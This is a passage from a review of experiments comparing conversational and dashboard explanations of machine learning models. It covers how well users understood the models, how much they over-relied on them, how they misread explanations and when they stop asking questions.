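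The task may also have made the benefit easier to find. In a pre-study with 80 computer science students, the researchers used a diabetes dataset, but the students struggled with the medical terms and couldn't remember numerical thresholds. Some looked things up online or guessed. The income data had familiar attributes, most of them categorical. The result may not carry over to a model like our credit model, where the difference between four and seven accounts matters.

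### Why choosing might have helped

The static group had all the answers, while the interactive participants saw only the ones they clicked on, so extra information can't explain the result.

Mindlin and colleagues suggest that people think harder when they have to decide what to ask. In our credit example, an applicant choosing between "Why 31?" and "What if I opened another account?" may notice that these are different questions, while someone reading a complete report could see both answers without noticing the difference.

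The static group may also have skimmed the report. Its members often kept the same predictions after the learning phase, and their initial and final test scores were correlated (0.43), while the interactive group showed no significant correlation. This fits the idea that the static group relied more on what they already believed about incomes.

Having less to read may also have helped the interactive participants learn more, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because those who improved most had selected more questions. Time could matter too, but the researchers did not report how long each group spent on the explanations.

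*SimXAI* cites this experiment as evidence that conversational explanations improve understanding, but the experiment more precisely supports letting people choose the next explanation. A dashboard with a question on each tab might have worked just as well.

### Finding answers with a chat or a dashboard

Slack and colleagues compared TalkToModel with explainerdashboard, a popular open-source dashboard with similar functions. They asked people which tool they preferred and measured how well they answered questions with each. The participants were 45 healthcare workers, nearly all without machine learning experience, and 13 people with graduate-level training in machine learning. After a tutorial, they used the two tools in random order. Each multiple-choice question included the option "Could not determine".

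| | Healthcare workers, dashboard | Healthcare workers, TalkToModel | Machine learning group, dashboard | Machine learning group, TalkToModel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 75% | 86% | 74% | 94% |
| Correct, out of those answered | 66% | 92% | 63% | 100% |
| Correct, out of all questions | 49% | 79% | 46% | 94% |

Participants also answered faster with TalkToModel, taking a median of 76 seconds per question compared with 159 with the dashboard. About 78% of the healthcare workers and 69% of the machine learning group felt more confident in their answers with it. The machine learning group was still divided about using it in future, and one member said they would "almost always rather look at the data myself".

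Nearly half of the mistakes participants made with the dashboard came from two questions about which inputs mattered most for a single patient. To answer them, participants had to open the right tab, select the patient and rank the inputs. With TalkToModel, they could type the question and read the ranking in the reply.

That is a practical advantage, but the study tested whether participants could find answers more than whether they understood the model. One question was whether glucose mattered more than age for a particular patient. A participant could type this into TalkToModel almost word for word and copy the answer, without knowing what "mattered more" meant or being able to predict the outcome for the next patient.

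TalkToModel and the dashboard did not offer exactly the same explanations. In *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026) removed this difference by connecting a chat and a dashboard to the same heart disease model and the same explanation methods. They recruited ten people with healthcare backgrounds but excluded five whose questionnaires showed signs of AI assistance or other bad faith.

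The remaining five all made the same mistake with the dashboard. When asked which input had contributed most to one patient's prediction, they gave the most important input for the model overall, which the dashboard showed in a neighbouring panel. With the chat, four of the five correctly answered the matching question about another patient. Slack and colleagues' participants had trouble with the same kind of question, so this weakness of dashboards is probably real, but five people are too few to measure its size.

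The chat led one participant to make a different mistake. When asked to describe the predictive model, the participant named Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the language model that ran the chat, instead of the small decision tree that made the predictions. Someone who confuses the two can't judge how reliable the predictions are.

Participants found the chat easier and clearer but trusted it no more than the dashboard. Barbu and colleagues interviewed three of them, and all three wanted both in one tool. Krjutškov and colleagues had found a clearer preference in their energy study, where all three experts favoured the chat. The experts scored 100% with the chat and 93% with the dashboard, but with only three people, that gap may be just one or two answers. A study by He and colleagues also compared a conversation with a dashboard, but mainly to examine over-reliance.

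### Talking to an expert about an explanation

People may also need help reading the explanation itself. In *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?*, Zhang, Yang and Li (2023) studied this with 120 students and staff at a university in Singapore. Each participant saw explanations of image classifiers from one of two methods. LIME outlines the parts of a photo that support the prediction, while Grad-CAM overlays a heatmap showing how much each part contributed.

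Half of the participants then discussed an example in a text chat with what they believed was an AI system, but a human expert wrote the replies (a Wizard-of-Oz study). The other half instead reread the static explanation for 15 minutes, the average length of the conversations.

Everyone took the same test before and after. For each of five photos, three classifiers had made the same prediction, and participants had to use the explanations to choose the one that would be most accurate on new photos. For a photo of a Siamese cat, the right choice was the classifier that relied on the cat's head and body and ignored the background. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

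| Method and group | Correct before | Correct after | Self-rated understanding before (1 to 7) | Self-rated understanding after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, conversation | 38% | 53% | 4.0 | 5.3 |
| LIME, rereading | 37% | 40% | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Grad-CAM, conversation | 82% | 92% | 4.2 | 5.4 |
| Grad-CAM, rereading | 81% | 79% | 4.1 | 4.4 |

The conversation group improved significantly more, but the gains were only between half and three quarters of a photo on a five-photo test. After discussing LIME, participants rated their understanding at 5.3 out of 7 but still chose the wrong classifier almost half the time.

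The conversations suggest why rereading helped so little. Several participants thought that a heatmap recorded the animal's temperature, and one asked whether the method needed a heat sensor. Others believed that the classifier used LIME to make its predictions. The researchers often hadn't anticipated such questions, so they couldn't have answered them on the static page.

The page could now include a sentence explaining that the colours don't show temperature. The experiment compared an expert's answers with a page that lacked them, so it can't show whether a better page would have worked equally well. Zhang and colleagues also picked photos for which the more accurate classifiers had the more sensible explanations. Their test therefore measures whether people can read a good explanation, but not whether they would notice a bad one.

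### Replacing the expert with software

Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested an automated system called EMCEE. They built it by training LLaVA-1.5, an open model that handles images and text, on conversations the model had generated itself. A separate program filtered out replies it classified as false.

The researchers randomly assigned 60 people to talk to EMCEE, talk to the original LLaVA-1.5, or reread the static explanation for 15 minutes. They used the same kind of test as before, but with four explanation methods instead of two. The table shows the results averaged over the four methods.

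| Group | Correct before | Correct after | Self-rated understanding before (1 to 7) | Self-rated understanding after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rereading | 45% | 47% | 4.15 | 4.10 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 46% | 54% | 3.90 | 4.70 |
| EMCEE | 46% | 67% | 3.90 | 5.20 |

EMCEE's users improved on about one photo in five. With LIME and Grad-CAM, they gained 16 and 12 percentage points respectively, close to the 15 and 10 that people had gained from talking to a human expert. These figures are rough because only five people used each combination of system and explanation method.

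People who used LLaVA-1.5 improved their scores by less than half a photo, yet they rated their own understanding 0.8 points higher than before. Annotators judged 70% to 77% of its sampled answers factually correct, depending on the type of question, compared with 80% to 87% for EMCEE. People can feel that they understand much more after a conversation even when many of the answers were wrong and their performance has barely changed. LLaVA-1.5 is an old model, and current ones would probably make fewer factual mistakes.

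### Explainers that adapt to the listener

Attempts to have software adjust an explanation to the listener, as a human expert can, have produced mixed results. Mindlin and colleagues, summarizing earlier work, report that *A Study on the Benefits and Drawbacks of Adaptivity in AI-generated Explanations* (Robrecht, Rothgänger and Kopp, 2023) found that interactive explanations could improve objective understanding, but also took more time and could leave people less satisfied. They also cite Axelsson and Skantze, who used adaptive strategies to present art in a gallery and found no consistent advantage over non-adaptive presentations.

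*SNAPE-PM* (2025) describes a program that estimates the listener's expertise and attentiveness as it explains. In simulations with four invented listeners, its explanations for the slowest listener were about three and a half times as long as those for the fastest. This confirms that the program adapts, but no people took part, so the simulations can't show whether anyone would learn more. When Fichtel and colleagues prompted Llama to adapt to real people, the conversations got longer but comprehension did not measurably improve.

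Interaction without dialogue can also help. In 2019, Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues tested an interface that let people change a model's inputs and watch its prediction change. People understood the model better with the interactive version, but Mindlin and colleagues point out that the study did not measure what people could already guess without explanations. Interactive explanations also generally take longer, as the review in *On Selective, Mutable and Dialogic XAI* found.

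The extra time is a drawback for a busy doctor. It also makes experiments harder to interpret, since people may learn more only because they spend longer on an explanation. In both studies with image classifiers, the rereading group therefore had as much time as an average conversation took.

### A similar experiment in 2026

No published study seems to have repeated the income experiment. The closest is Kruschel and colleagues' bike rental study, in which people who used an AI assistant understood the model no better than people who used a fixed set of questions and answers. The researchers deliberately trained the model on too little data so that it would make noticeable errors, such as predicting more rentals in strong wind.

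In the learning phase, participants estimated rentals for 16 cases while viewing the model's charts, and then learned the true numbers. They could consult the assistant or the fixed answers only during this phase. In the test that followed, their estimates were off by 99 rentals on average, compared with 121 for the model. The average error was 101 in the assistant group and 98 in the fixed-answer group, which was not a significant difference. When asked where the model was least reliable, the groups were right 34% and 31% of the time, compared with 17% expected from guessing.

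This doesn't contradict the income experiment, because Kruschel and colleagues' study was small enough to have missed a benefit as large as the one Mindlin and colleagues found. More importantly, people with the fixed answers could also choose what to look up and when. If that choice is what helped in the income experiment, both of Kruschel and colleagues' groups had it, and the assistant added only free typing and replies tailored to the question.

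### Separating content, order, effort and personal contact

Conversation can simultaneously change what information people get, the order in which they get it, how much effort they put in, and whether they feel that someone is responding to them personally. Researchers can attribute a benefit to one of these only if the groups they compare are alike in the other three.

| Comparison | Content | Order | Effort | Personal contact |
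|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mindlin and colleagues: choosing questions or reading a report | Same answers available | Different | Different | Very little in either group |
| Slack and colleagues: TalkToModel or dashboard | Similar | Different | Different | Chat in one condition |
| Barbu and colleagues: chat or dashboard | Same methods | Different | Different | Chat in one condition |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2023: expert or rereading | Different | Different | Different, but in similar time | Hidden human expert in one group |
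| Zhang and colleagues, 2025: EMCEE or LLaVA-1.5 | Different quality of answers | Up to the user in both groups | Similar | Chat in both groups |
| Kruschel and colleagues: assistant or fixed answers | Similar topics | Up to the user in both groups | Typing or looking up | Chat in one group |

Contact with a human doesn't seem necessary. Participants in the Wizard-of-Oz study believed they were talking to software, and EMCEE's users improved without a human expert. A chat with software may still feel personal, but the quality of the answers must matter too, because EMCEE's users improved more than LLaVA-1.5's in the same chat format.

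The comparison of those two systems comes closest to isolating the effect of content within a conversation. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) tested content without conversation by adding text from a language model to explanation charts. The text raised perceived understanding and trust among 128 people, and a second group of 63 showed the same pattern. Conversational explanations may therefore appeal to people partly because they put a chart into sentences, which a static page can also do. However, the study measured only people's impressions, and the LLaVA-1.5 results are a reason not to treat those as evidence of understanding.

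More explanations don't always help. Mindlin and colleagues cite an experiment by Hase and Bansal in which combining several explanation methods did not significantly improve people's predictions of a model's output. They also cite Baniecki and colleagues, who found that specialists understood a model's mistakes better after a fixed sequence of explanations, which they hadn't chosen, than after a single one.

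None of these experiments isolates the effect of the order of the answers or the effort of choosing them. Mindlin and colleagues made the same answers available to both groups and used no human explainer, but the interactive group chose its answers and differed from the static group in how many it read and in what order. A further experiment could separate these effects by giving each member of a new group the same answers, in the same order, that an interactive participant had picked. If the new group did as well as the interactive group, the selection and order of the answers would explain the benefit. If it did worse, the act of choosing would account for at least part of the benefit.

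## Experiments on over-reliance and misread explanations

People who understand a model better should be better at noticing when it is wrong. Most of the experiments comparing conversation with other formats tested only whether people understood the model or could find answers about it. He et al. also tested the decisions people made when using a model that sometimes gave bad advice.

### Loan decisions with a fallible model

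Each participant judged ten loan applications, each described by eleven facts such as the applicant's income and the size of the loan. They decided whether the applicant was creditworthy and named the three facts that had influenced them most. Then they saw the model's advice and could change their answer. In a pilot, people working without advice had got about 60% of the cases right. The researchers therefore chose ten cases of which the model got seven right, so that its advice would be useful but sometimes wrong.

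The 306 participants formed five groups, which differed in the help that came with the advice:

- **No explanation:** the advice alone.
- **Dashboard:** five explanation methods on separate tabs.
- **Menu chat:** the same five methods, reached by clicking on questions.
- **Menu chat with own criteria:** the same chat, which also brought up the three facts the participant had named, for example by offering to show how one of them affects the model's predictions. The researchers hoped this would make people compare their own reasons with the model's.
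- **GPT-4 chat:** participants typed questions or picked suggested ones, and GPT-4 chose the method and put the result into words.

The researchers' measure of correct self-reliance uses only the cases in which the participant was right at first and the model was wrong:

Correct self-reliance = (right answers kept despite wrong advice) / (right answers that met wrong advice)

Someone who never gives up a right answer scores 1, and someone who always does scores 0. A matching measure, which we can call correct switching, is the share of wrong answers that people changed after getting right advice.

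| Group | Minutes spent | Agreement with the model | Correct self-reliance | Correct switching | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 22 | 74% | 0.57 | 0.35 | 62% |
| Dashboard | 34 | 86% | 0.29 | 0.50 | 65% |
| Menu chat | 52 | 89% | 0.23 | 0.60 | 67% |
| Menu chat with own criteria | 45 | 85% | 0.26 | 0.52 | 64% |
| GPT-4 chat | 62 | 89% | 0.11 | 0.48 | 63% |

People who saw any kind of explanation agreed with the model more and gave up more of their own right answers. Self-reliance was significantly lower in all four groups with explanations than in the group without. It was also significantly lower with GPT-4 than with the dashboard, while the menu chats did not differ significantly from the dashboard. Compared with no explanation, self-reliance was 0.28 lower with the dashboard and 0.46 lower with GPT-4. Having any explanation therefore seems to reduce self-reliance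 more than conversation does, and only the GPT-4 group provides evidence that conversation reduces it further.

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.059). A rough calculation shows why it barely changed. Suppose someone working alone correctly answers five of the seven cases the model gets right and one of the three it gets wrong, for a score of six out of ten. At the menu chat's rates, this person would gain 1.2 right answers by switching to the model's answer and lose 0.8, ending with about 6.4. At the GPT-4 chat's rates, they would gain about 1.0 and lose 0.9, ending with 6.1.

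Anyone who had followed the model every time would have scored 70%, higher than any group's average. When a model is more accurate than its users, they can raise their accuracy by following it more often, even blindly. But a bank that asks employees to review a model's decisions wants them to catch its mistakes, and the GPT-4 group caught them least often.

The size of the effect is uncertain. The model made only three mistakes, so each participant's self-reliance score depends on at most three decisions. The GPT-4 group was a follow-up outside the preregistered plan, so participants may not have been assigned to it entirely at random. They also spent almost twice as long on the study as the dashboard group, and some may have accepted the model's advice because they were tired. Some asked GPT-4 for its own opinion of an applicant, and if it repeated the model's advice, they may have mistaken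 this for an independent second opinion.

### Did the chats improve understanding?

A preregistered test by He and colleagues found no support for their abstract's claim that the conversational interface "can bring about a better understanding of the AI system" than a dashboard. Participants rated their understanding of the influential inputs, their understanding of the system, and how much they had learned over the ten cases. These ratings did not differ significantly between the dashboard and the two menu chats after adjusting for participants' general tendency to trust automation and their technical background.

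The abstract reports small differences in favour of the menu chat, but the researchers describe them in their discussion as non-significant. The same is true of trust. People with a dashboard or menu chat found the model more understandable and predictable than people without explanations did, but the chats had no significant advantage over the dashboard.

The researchers also measured understanding without relying on ratings, by comparing the three facts each participant named as most influential with the SHAP ranking of all eleven. The top-ranked fact was worth 11 points, the next 10, and so on down to 1, with extra weight on the fact a participant named first. The GPT-4 group scored significantly lower than the dashboard group and both menu-chat groups, even though it had called up SHAP attributions more often than the menu-chat groups.

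This is weaker evidence of poor understanding than it sounds. Participants were asked which facts had influenced their own decision, not which had influenced the model, so the score partly measures whether they adopted the model's reasons. Someone who saw that the model relied on the wrong facts, and therefore ignored them, would score low despite understanding the model well.

### Was an illusion of understanding to blame?

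He and colleagues suggest that people trusted the model when they shouldn't have because they overrated their own understanding, an error known as the illusion of explanatory depth. Some of their results fit this explanation. Participants who rated their understanding of the influential inputs higher tended to have lower self-reliance (a correlation of −0.29), as did those who found the explanations more useful (−0.30). *Can AI Help Explain AI?* likewise found that explanatory text increased trust through perceived understanding, although both were measured by ratings, which may not predict whether anyone follows bad advice.

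But nobody in the loan study compared how well participants thought they understood the model with how well they could predict its output, so the illusion is an inference. Three other results count against it:

- Participants who scored higher on the test based on SHAP rankings also had lower self-reliance (−0.30). If false understanding were the cause, real understanding should have protected people. The flaw in that test makes this hard to interpret, because people who adopt the model's reasons will naturally tend to accept its advice.
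- The GPT-4 group followed wrong advice most often, but it tended to trust the model less than the other groups with explanations did. An illusion that worked through trust should have produced the opposite.
- People with a greater general tendency to trust automation gave higher ratings for understanding and also followed more bad advice. This could produce the correlation between the two without any illusion.

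The illusion of understanding remains plausible, since LLaVA-1.5's users in the image experiment also felt they understood much more, though their scores had barely improved. A simpler account is that an explanation of wrong advice gives people reasons to accept it. Participants who rightly thought an applicant was creditworthy then saw a list of facts that had counted against the applicant, which the GPT-4 group read as fluent prose. People can find such reasons persuasive without overrating their understanding of the model.

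### More recent evidence on reliance

In *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026) had 57 people check 20 drone security alerts from a model that was wrong about six of them. They report correct self-reliance of 0.57 without explanations, 0.29 with a dashboard and 0.11 with a chat.

He and colleagues had published exactly these figures for their corresponding groups. The averages and standard deviations for agreement and switching are also identical to two decimal places, as are the test statistics, although one study compared five groups and the other three. The drone paper does not cite the loan study. Two independent experiments would almost never match this closely, so the drone study can't count as separate evidence unless someone can explain the match.

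Other recent experiments tested written explanations without a conversation, and their results differ:

- In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people who saw only a model's prediction followed it more often when it was right than when it was wrong. Explanations written by a language model made them follow wrong predictions more, by at least as much as right ones, and did not improve their accuracy.
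- *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode incorrect advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, which was not a significant difference. Here the explanations made people more willing to accept good advice but no better at rejecting bad advice.
- *Show me the evidence* (2026) describes a fact-checking task in which the explanations picked out relevant parts of the evidence and described how each had contributed to the verdict. People with these explanations did not rely on incorrect advice more than people without any.
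- *From Text to Trust* (2025) describes an algorithm that uses data on how people reacted to earlier explanations to decide which ones to show, and shows them step by step. It made people more accurate and reduced over-reliance compared with other ways of choosing the explanations.

So explanations in words do not always lead to over-reliance. The result may have been better in the fact-checking task because readers could compare the explanation with the evidence. A loan reviewer who reads that low income counted against an applicant can check the income, but not whether it should have counted so much.

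Trust ratings may not reveal over-reliance either. Zheng and colleagues found that people accepted more wrong recommendations after answering an assistant's questions, but found no increase in their general trust.

### What people read into an explanation

He and colleagues recorded whether people followed the advice, but not what they took the charts to mean. Xuan and colleagues examined this by interviewing nine people who had applied for a credit card before and had no training in machine learning. The interviewees saw three explanations, one at a time, of why a credit model had given an applicant called Alex a score of 31. They used each one to answer four questions, such as which inputs had mattered most and what would raise the score to 50.

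No single explanation could answer all four questions. Interviewees generally read what was on the chart correctly, but when the answer wasn't there, they often inferred one by guessing how the chart worked.

| Explanation | Unsupported conclusion | Interviewees (of 9) | Their assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | What happens if an input increases | 4 | The plus or minus sign shows which way to change it |
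| Feature attribution | What would bring the score to 50 | 3 | The signs show what to change |
| Counterfactual explanation | Which inputs mattered most | 7 | Inputs in the smallest change must be the most important |
| Counterfactual explanation | Whether an input raised or lowered the score | 4 | An input that has to go up must have pulled the score down |
| ICE curve | Which inputs mattered most | 9 | The steepest or most striking curve belongs to the most important input |
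| ICE curve | Whether an input raised or lowered the score | 6 | The curve's position at the present value shows its contribution |
| ICE curve | What happens for other applicants | 9 | The same trend holds for everyone |

The first error in the table is how our credit applicant might misread the −8. One interviewee saw minus signs on three inputs and reasoned that "their values were low and we need to increase them".

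All nine made a less obvious error with ICE curves. In our credit example, length of credit history contributes 0 to the applicant's score, and it would still contribute 0 if its ICE curve were the steepest of the four. An ICE curve shows how the score would change if an input changed, while an attribution shows how much the input's difference from a reference case has already changed the score.

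Xuan and colleagues call these explanations "leaky", after the leaky abstraction, a programmer's term for a simplified tool that people can't use properly without knowing the details it hides. A feature attribution hides the comparison with the reference applicant. Whether that makes the chart leaky depends on the user's question. Someone who only wants to know what lowered the score doesn't need that detail, but someone deciding whether to open an account does.

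The interviewees then saw all three explanations on one dashboard. Together these contained every answer, but seeing them all did not reliably help. People tended to settle on the chart they found easiest and use the others to confirm what they already thought. One had inferred the most important inputs from ICE curves, found a similar order in the attribution, and took this as proof that the curves had been the right chart to use. Another couldn't make sense of the attribution and ignored it.

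Finally, they questioned an ordinary conversational explainer, in which a language model chose a suitable method for each question. This made it easier for them to get the right information, but they often kept their old misreadings. One interviewee read about feature attributions and still wanted to use ICE curves to find the most important inputs, because the curves also showed the effect of changes. The explainer had answered the question without mentioning that the earlier chart couldn't be used to answer it.

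The setting probably encouraged some of these mistakes. Asking which three inputs mattered most implies that the chart contains the answer, so a polite interviewee will look for one. Everyone had also committed to answers aloud before using the dashboard and the explainer, which may have made them reluctant to change their minds. Nine interviews are enough to identify kinds of error but too few to estimate how common each one is.

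### The Explanation Navigator

Xuan and colleagues based their solution on research into how people correct false beliefs. Giving someone the right information often leaves the old belief in place. A refutation text works better: it states the mistaken belief, explains why it is wrong and gives the correct account. Their system, the Explanation Navigator, does something similar in conversation. It keeps the original explanation on the screen and handles each question in four steps:

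1. **Identify the information need.** Work out what the user wants to learn from the question.
2. **Check the scope.** Compare this with a description of the current explanation's purpose, how the software produces it, and what nobody can infer from it.
3. **Disclose the scope.** If the explanation can't answer the question, tell the user so and give the reason.
4. **Switch to a suitable explanation.** Present one that can answer the question, and explain why it is suitable.

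If the current explanation is enough, the system answers from it and skips the last two steps.

Suppose our applicant is looking at the table of points and asks, "Should I open more accounts?" An ordinary explainer would compute an ICE curve and answer no. The applicant would then know not to open more accounts, but might still believe that a minus sign means "too low" and misread another input the same way. The Navigator would first explain that the −8 comes from comparing seven accounts with the reference applicant's four, so it can't show what an eighth would do. It would then present the curve, on which the score falls from 31 to 28.

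### A test with 316 people

Xuan and colleagues tested the Navigator online with feature attributions and ICE curves. Each participant saw one type of explanation, in one of three conditions. The first group had the explanation and a short note on what it shows. The second group could also question a chatbot that stopped after disclosing the scope, and the third had the full Navigator.

Everyone first practised on two applicants, and the chat groups had to ask a minimum number of questions. Everyone then took a test on two new applicants without the chatbot. Four of the ten test questions could be answered from the explanation. For the other six, the correct choice was "cannot tell from this explanation".

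| Measure | Explanation only | Scope disclosure | Full Navigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable questions recognised, feature attribution | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Unanswerable questions recognised, ICE curves | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |
| Answerable questions correct, feature attribution | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |
| Average minutes in the study | 10.1 | 15.7 | 16.2 |

The results in the first column confirm the interview findings in a much larger group, even though participants now had "cannot tell" as an option. For feature attributions, the unanswerable questions had three or four options each, so 28.7% is about what random clicking would produce. The 16.4% for ICE curves is probably worse than random, which suggests people were confidently reading something into the curves.

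All the improvements in recognising unanswerable questions were significant, including those from scope disclosure to the full Navigator. The full Navigator also raised scores on answerable questions by about 13 percentage points for both types of explanation, so people had not simply learned to choose "cannot tell" more often, which would have lowered those scores.

Participants found the explanations about equally easy to understand in all three conditions, despite large differences in how well they recognised the limits. Their own impressions would therefore have hidden most of the effect. With feature attributions, people who had only scope disclosure rated the explanation as less detailed than those who had no chat at all, probably because they had become aware of what was missing. The rating recovered in the full Navigator group.

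The comparison between the two chat groups is the most convincing part of the experiment because both groups had the same instructions and spent almost the same amount of time. Pointing people to a suitable explanation clearly helped more than only telling them that the current one was unsuitable. Xuan and colleagues suggest that seeing the two explanations side by side made the limits of the first one clearer.

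The effect of the disclosure itself is harder to judge because the experiment had no group with an ordinary conversational explainer, which would have supplied a suitable explanation without mentioning the limits of the current one. The researchers left this explainer out because it had failed in the interviews, but those included only nine people, too few to be conclusive. Such a group might have done nearly as well as the full Navigator group.

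The chat groups had other advantages over the group without a chat. They spent over five minutes longer on the study, and only they were told that their goal in the practice phase was to find out what the explanation could and couldn't show. Everyone knew that the test would ask whether the chart contained enough information, but the chat groups had practised for it, and some of the sample questions they saw closely resembled those in the test.

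The Navigator was also partly prepared for the test, because its descriptions of each explanation included the recurring misreadings from the interviews, and the test asked about the same kinds of information. A bank that introduced a new type of chart would first have to find out how its customers misread it. Even with this preparation, the system chose the right tool for only 83 of 100 sampled questions, and people who had used it missed more than a third of the unanswerable questions.

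Some of the published totals also need checking. For feature attributions, Xuan and colleagues report an overall accuracy of 49.3% without a chat, but the scores for the four answerable and six unanswerable questions average 44.3%.

### What a follow-up answer has to do

When a follow-up question shows that the user misunderstood the previous answer, the system should correct the misunderstanding as well as supply the information. It needs to track which explanation the user is looking at, because the same question can reflect a misreading of one chart and a sensible use of another. For example, "Should I open more accounts?" needs no correction when the user is looking at an ICE curve.

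Over-reliance can be seen as a similar mistake. The five methods in the loan study described how the model had reached its advice, but none could show whether the advice was right. A participant who saw good reasons for the model's decision and concluded that the decision was good was inferring more than the explanation could support. The Navigator's test did not examine whether disclosing scope makes people less likely to follow wrong advice, and nobody else seems to have tested it.

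Disclosure alone might not be enough for that. A loan reviewer who knows that an attribution can't prove the model right still needs other evidence to judge the application, such as how often the model has been wrong about similar applicants. In the bike rental study by Kruschel and colleagues, the researchers gave participants some evidence of this kind by warning them that the model was imperfect and showing them the true figures in the learning phase. The participants went on to beat the model, but everyone got this feedback, so the study can't show how much it helped.

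Corrections also make answers longer. The Navigator adds less length by mentioning a limitation only when the user's question goes beyond the current explanation. But it can't correct people who don't ask, so the first answer has to rule out the most harmful misreading. A general description of the chart probably won't do this, since the participants without a chatbot had such a description and still recognised fewer than a third of the questions their chart couldn't answer.

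## Records of use: when people stop asking

A conversation can correct a user's misreading only while the user is still asking questions. Researchers studied why people stop looking for information long before there were chatbots to explain models, and their theories suggest several reasons. Conversation logs record when people stopped but give much less evidence of why.

### Good enough for the effort

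Finding things out takes time, so a sensible person stops before knowing everything. The social scientist Herbert Simon made this point against economists who treated people as perfect calculators of costs and benefits. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he proposed that a definition of rational behaviour should account for the chooser's limits. According to *Herbert Alexander Simon*, an entry in The Concise Encyclopedia of Economics, he argued that information about alternatives is costly and that nobody can know all the consequences of a decision. People therefore "satisfice", or settle for something good enough instead of searching for the best. A credit applicant who wants to know whether to reapply this month can stop asking at the first answer that tells them.

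Simon's idea leaves open how good is good enough. Pirolli and Card (1995), in *Information Foraging in Information Access Environments*, borrowed an answer from biologists who study how animals look for food. An animal in a patch of berries finds fewer the longer it stays, but moving to another patch takes time. Information foraging theory treats a collection of documents as a patch and measures success by the rate at which a person gains useful information:

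R = U / (T_s + T_h)

Here U is the value of the information gained, T_s is the time spent searching for sources, and T_h is the time spent using them. According to a theorem from biology, the best moment to leave a patch is when the rate of gain there has fallen to the average rate for the whole search, including time spent moving between patches.

Suppose it takes two minutes to log in and open a bank's chat, each answer takes another minute, and successive answers are worth 6, 4, 2 and 1 points to the user. One answer yields 6 points in three minutes (2 per minute), two yield 10 in four minutes (2.5 per minute), and three yield 12 in five minutes (2.4 per minute). A user with many such searches to do should therefore leave after two answers. If a better system puts the most useful information first, so that the answers are worth 10, 2 and 1 points, the user should leave after one answer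 (3.3 points per minute).

Better answers can therefore make conversations shorter. Pirolli and Card similarly predicted that if Scatter/Gather, a program that sorts documents into groups, listed the most relevant titles first, people would find more per minute and spend less time in each group. The *SimXAI* trial fits this pattern. People took fewer turns with the version that gave them more correct answers, so treating longer conversations as a success would have favored the worse version.

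The foraging models in *Information foraging* (Pirolli and Card, 1999) describe strategies that would work well, without claiming that people forage perfectly. People also have to guess how useful a source will be before they open it. Pirolli and Card modelled this as information scent, the use of nearby cues to judge the value of something further away. In a conversation, the wording of a suggested question is one such cue.

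### Five stopping rules

In 2007, Glenn Browne, Mitzi Pitts and James Wetherbe published an experiment in which 115 students searched the web for a television, a job and a map of an obscure battlefield, and then said why they had stopped. Gerhart and Windsor (2017), in *Cognitive Stopping Rules in a New Online Reality*, repeated it with 124 students and updated versions of the tasks. Both teams sorted the answers into five rules:

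| Rule | The person stops when | What a credit applicant might think |
|---|---|---|
| Mental list | They have covered everything on a list they made beforehand | "I know the reasons, what to change and when to reapply." |
| Single criterion | They have settled one particular point | "I only wanted to know about closing an account." |
| Magnitude threshold | They feel they have enough information | "That's enough to go on." |
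| Difference threshold | New information adds nothing | "The last two answers told me nothing new." |
| Representational stability | Their overall picture no longer changes | "Whatever I ask, late payments look like the main problem." |

The next table gives the share of students who used each rule, with the 2007 figure first and the 2017 figure second.

| Rule | Television | Job | Map |
|---|---|---|---|
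| Mental list | 55%, 54% | 55%, 50% | 12%, 6% |
| Single criterion | 16%, 24% | 12%, 17% | 3%, 6% |
| Magnitude threshold | 13%, 9% | 7%, 17% | 49%, 57% |
| Difference threshold | 0%, 6% | 1%, 2% | 7%, 11% |
| Representational stability | 9%, 7% | 3%, 6% | 20%, 19% |
| Other | 8%, 0% | 23%, 8% | 10%, 2% |

When students knew what they were looking for, about half worked through a list. Few could do this in the battlefield map search, where about half stopped when they felt they had enough information. Someone questioning a credit model for the first time is probably more like the students in the map search. If so, they will stop asking when they feel they know enough, and that feeling is only as reliable as their judgement of what they still don't know.

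The percentages are rough because students explained their own behaviour afterwards, and the three people who sorted the 2017 answers often disagreed at first (an agreement score of 0.396, where 1 is perfect). Gerhart and Windsor also excluded more than half of the 271 students who started, because they didn't finish all three tasks or didn't answer seriously. The table therefore probably omits some of the students who found searching least worthwhile.

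### Feeling that one understands

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil's experiments on the illusion of explanatory depth suggest that people's judgement of what they still don't know can be poor. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale of understanding, with examples of shallow, partial and deep knowledge. They then went through these steps:

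1. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zipper and a can opener.
2. They wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of how four of them work.
3. They answered a question about each that required knowing the mechanism.
4. They read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again.

Participants rated their understanding of the mechanisms lower after trying to explain them than before. They overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts such as capital cities, procedures such as cooking pasta, or the plots of films. Later researchers found this illusion of understanding in children and in both expert and novice adults.

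A model's prediction also results from a mechanism, so the same thing could happen to a credit applicant. An applicant who reads "Seven accounts: −8" may think they understand it. If they had to write down what would happen at six, seven and eight accounts, they might notice the gap in their understanding and ask about it.

*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that easy access to search engines and AI can strengthen the illusion of understanding, because people may believe they know whatever they could quickly look up. They may also mistake a shallow explanation for a deep one if they trust its source. Both ideas could plausibly apply to a chatbot that is always available and writes fluently.

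However, Rozenblit and Keil measured ratings, not decisions to stop. Their participants followed a fixed sequence and could not choose to ask for more. The claim that people with an inflated sense of understanding leave conversations early is a further inference.

### An invented example of when to ask

A simple rule combines these theories. Suppose a person asks another question as long as

p × V > c

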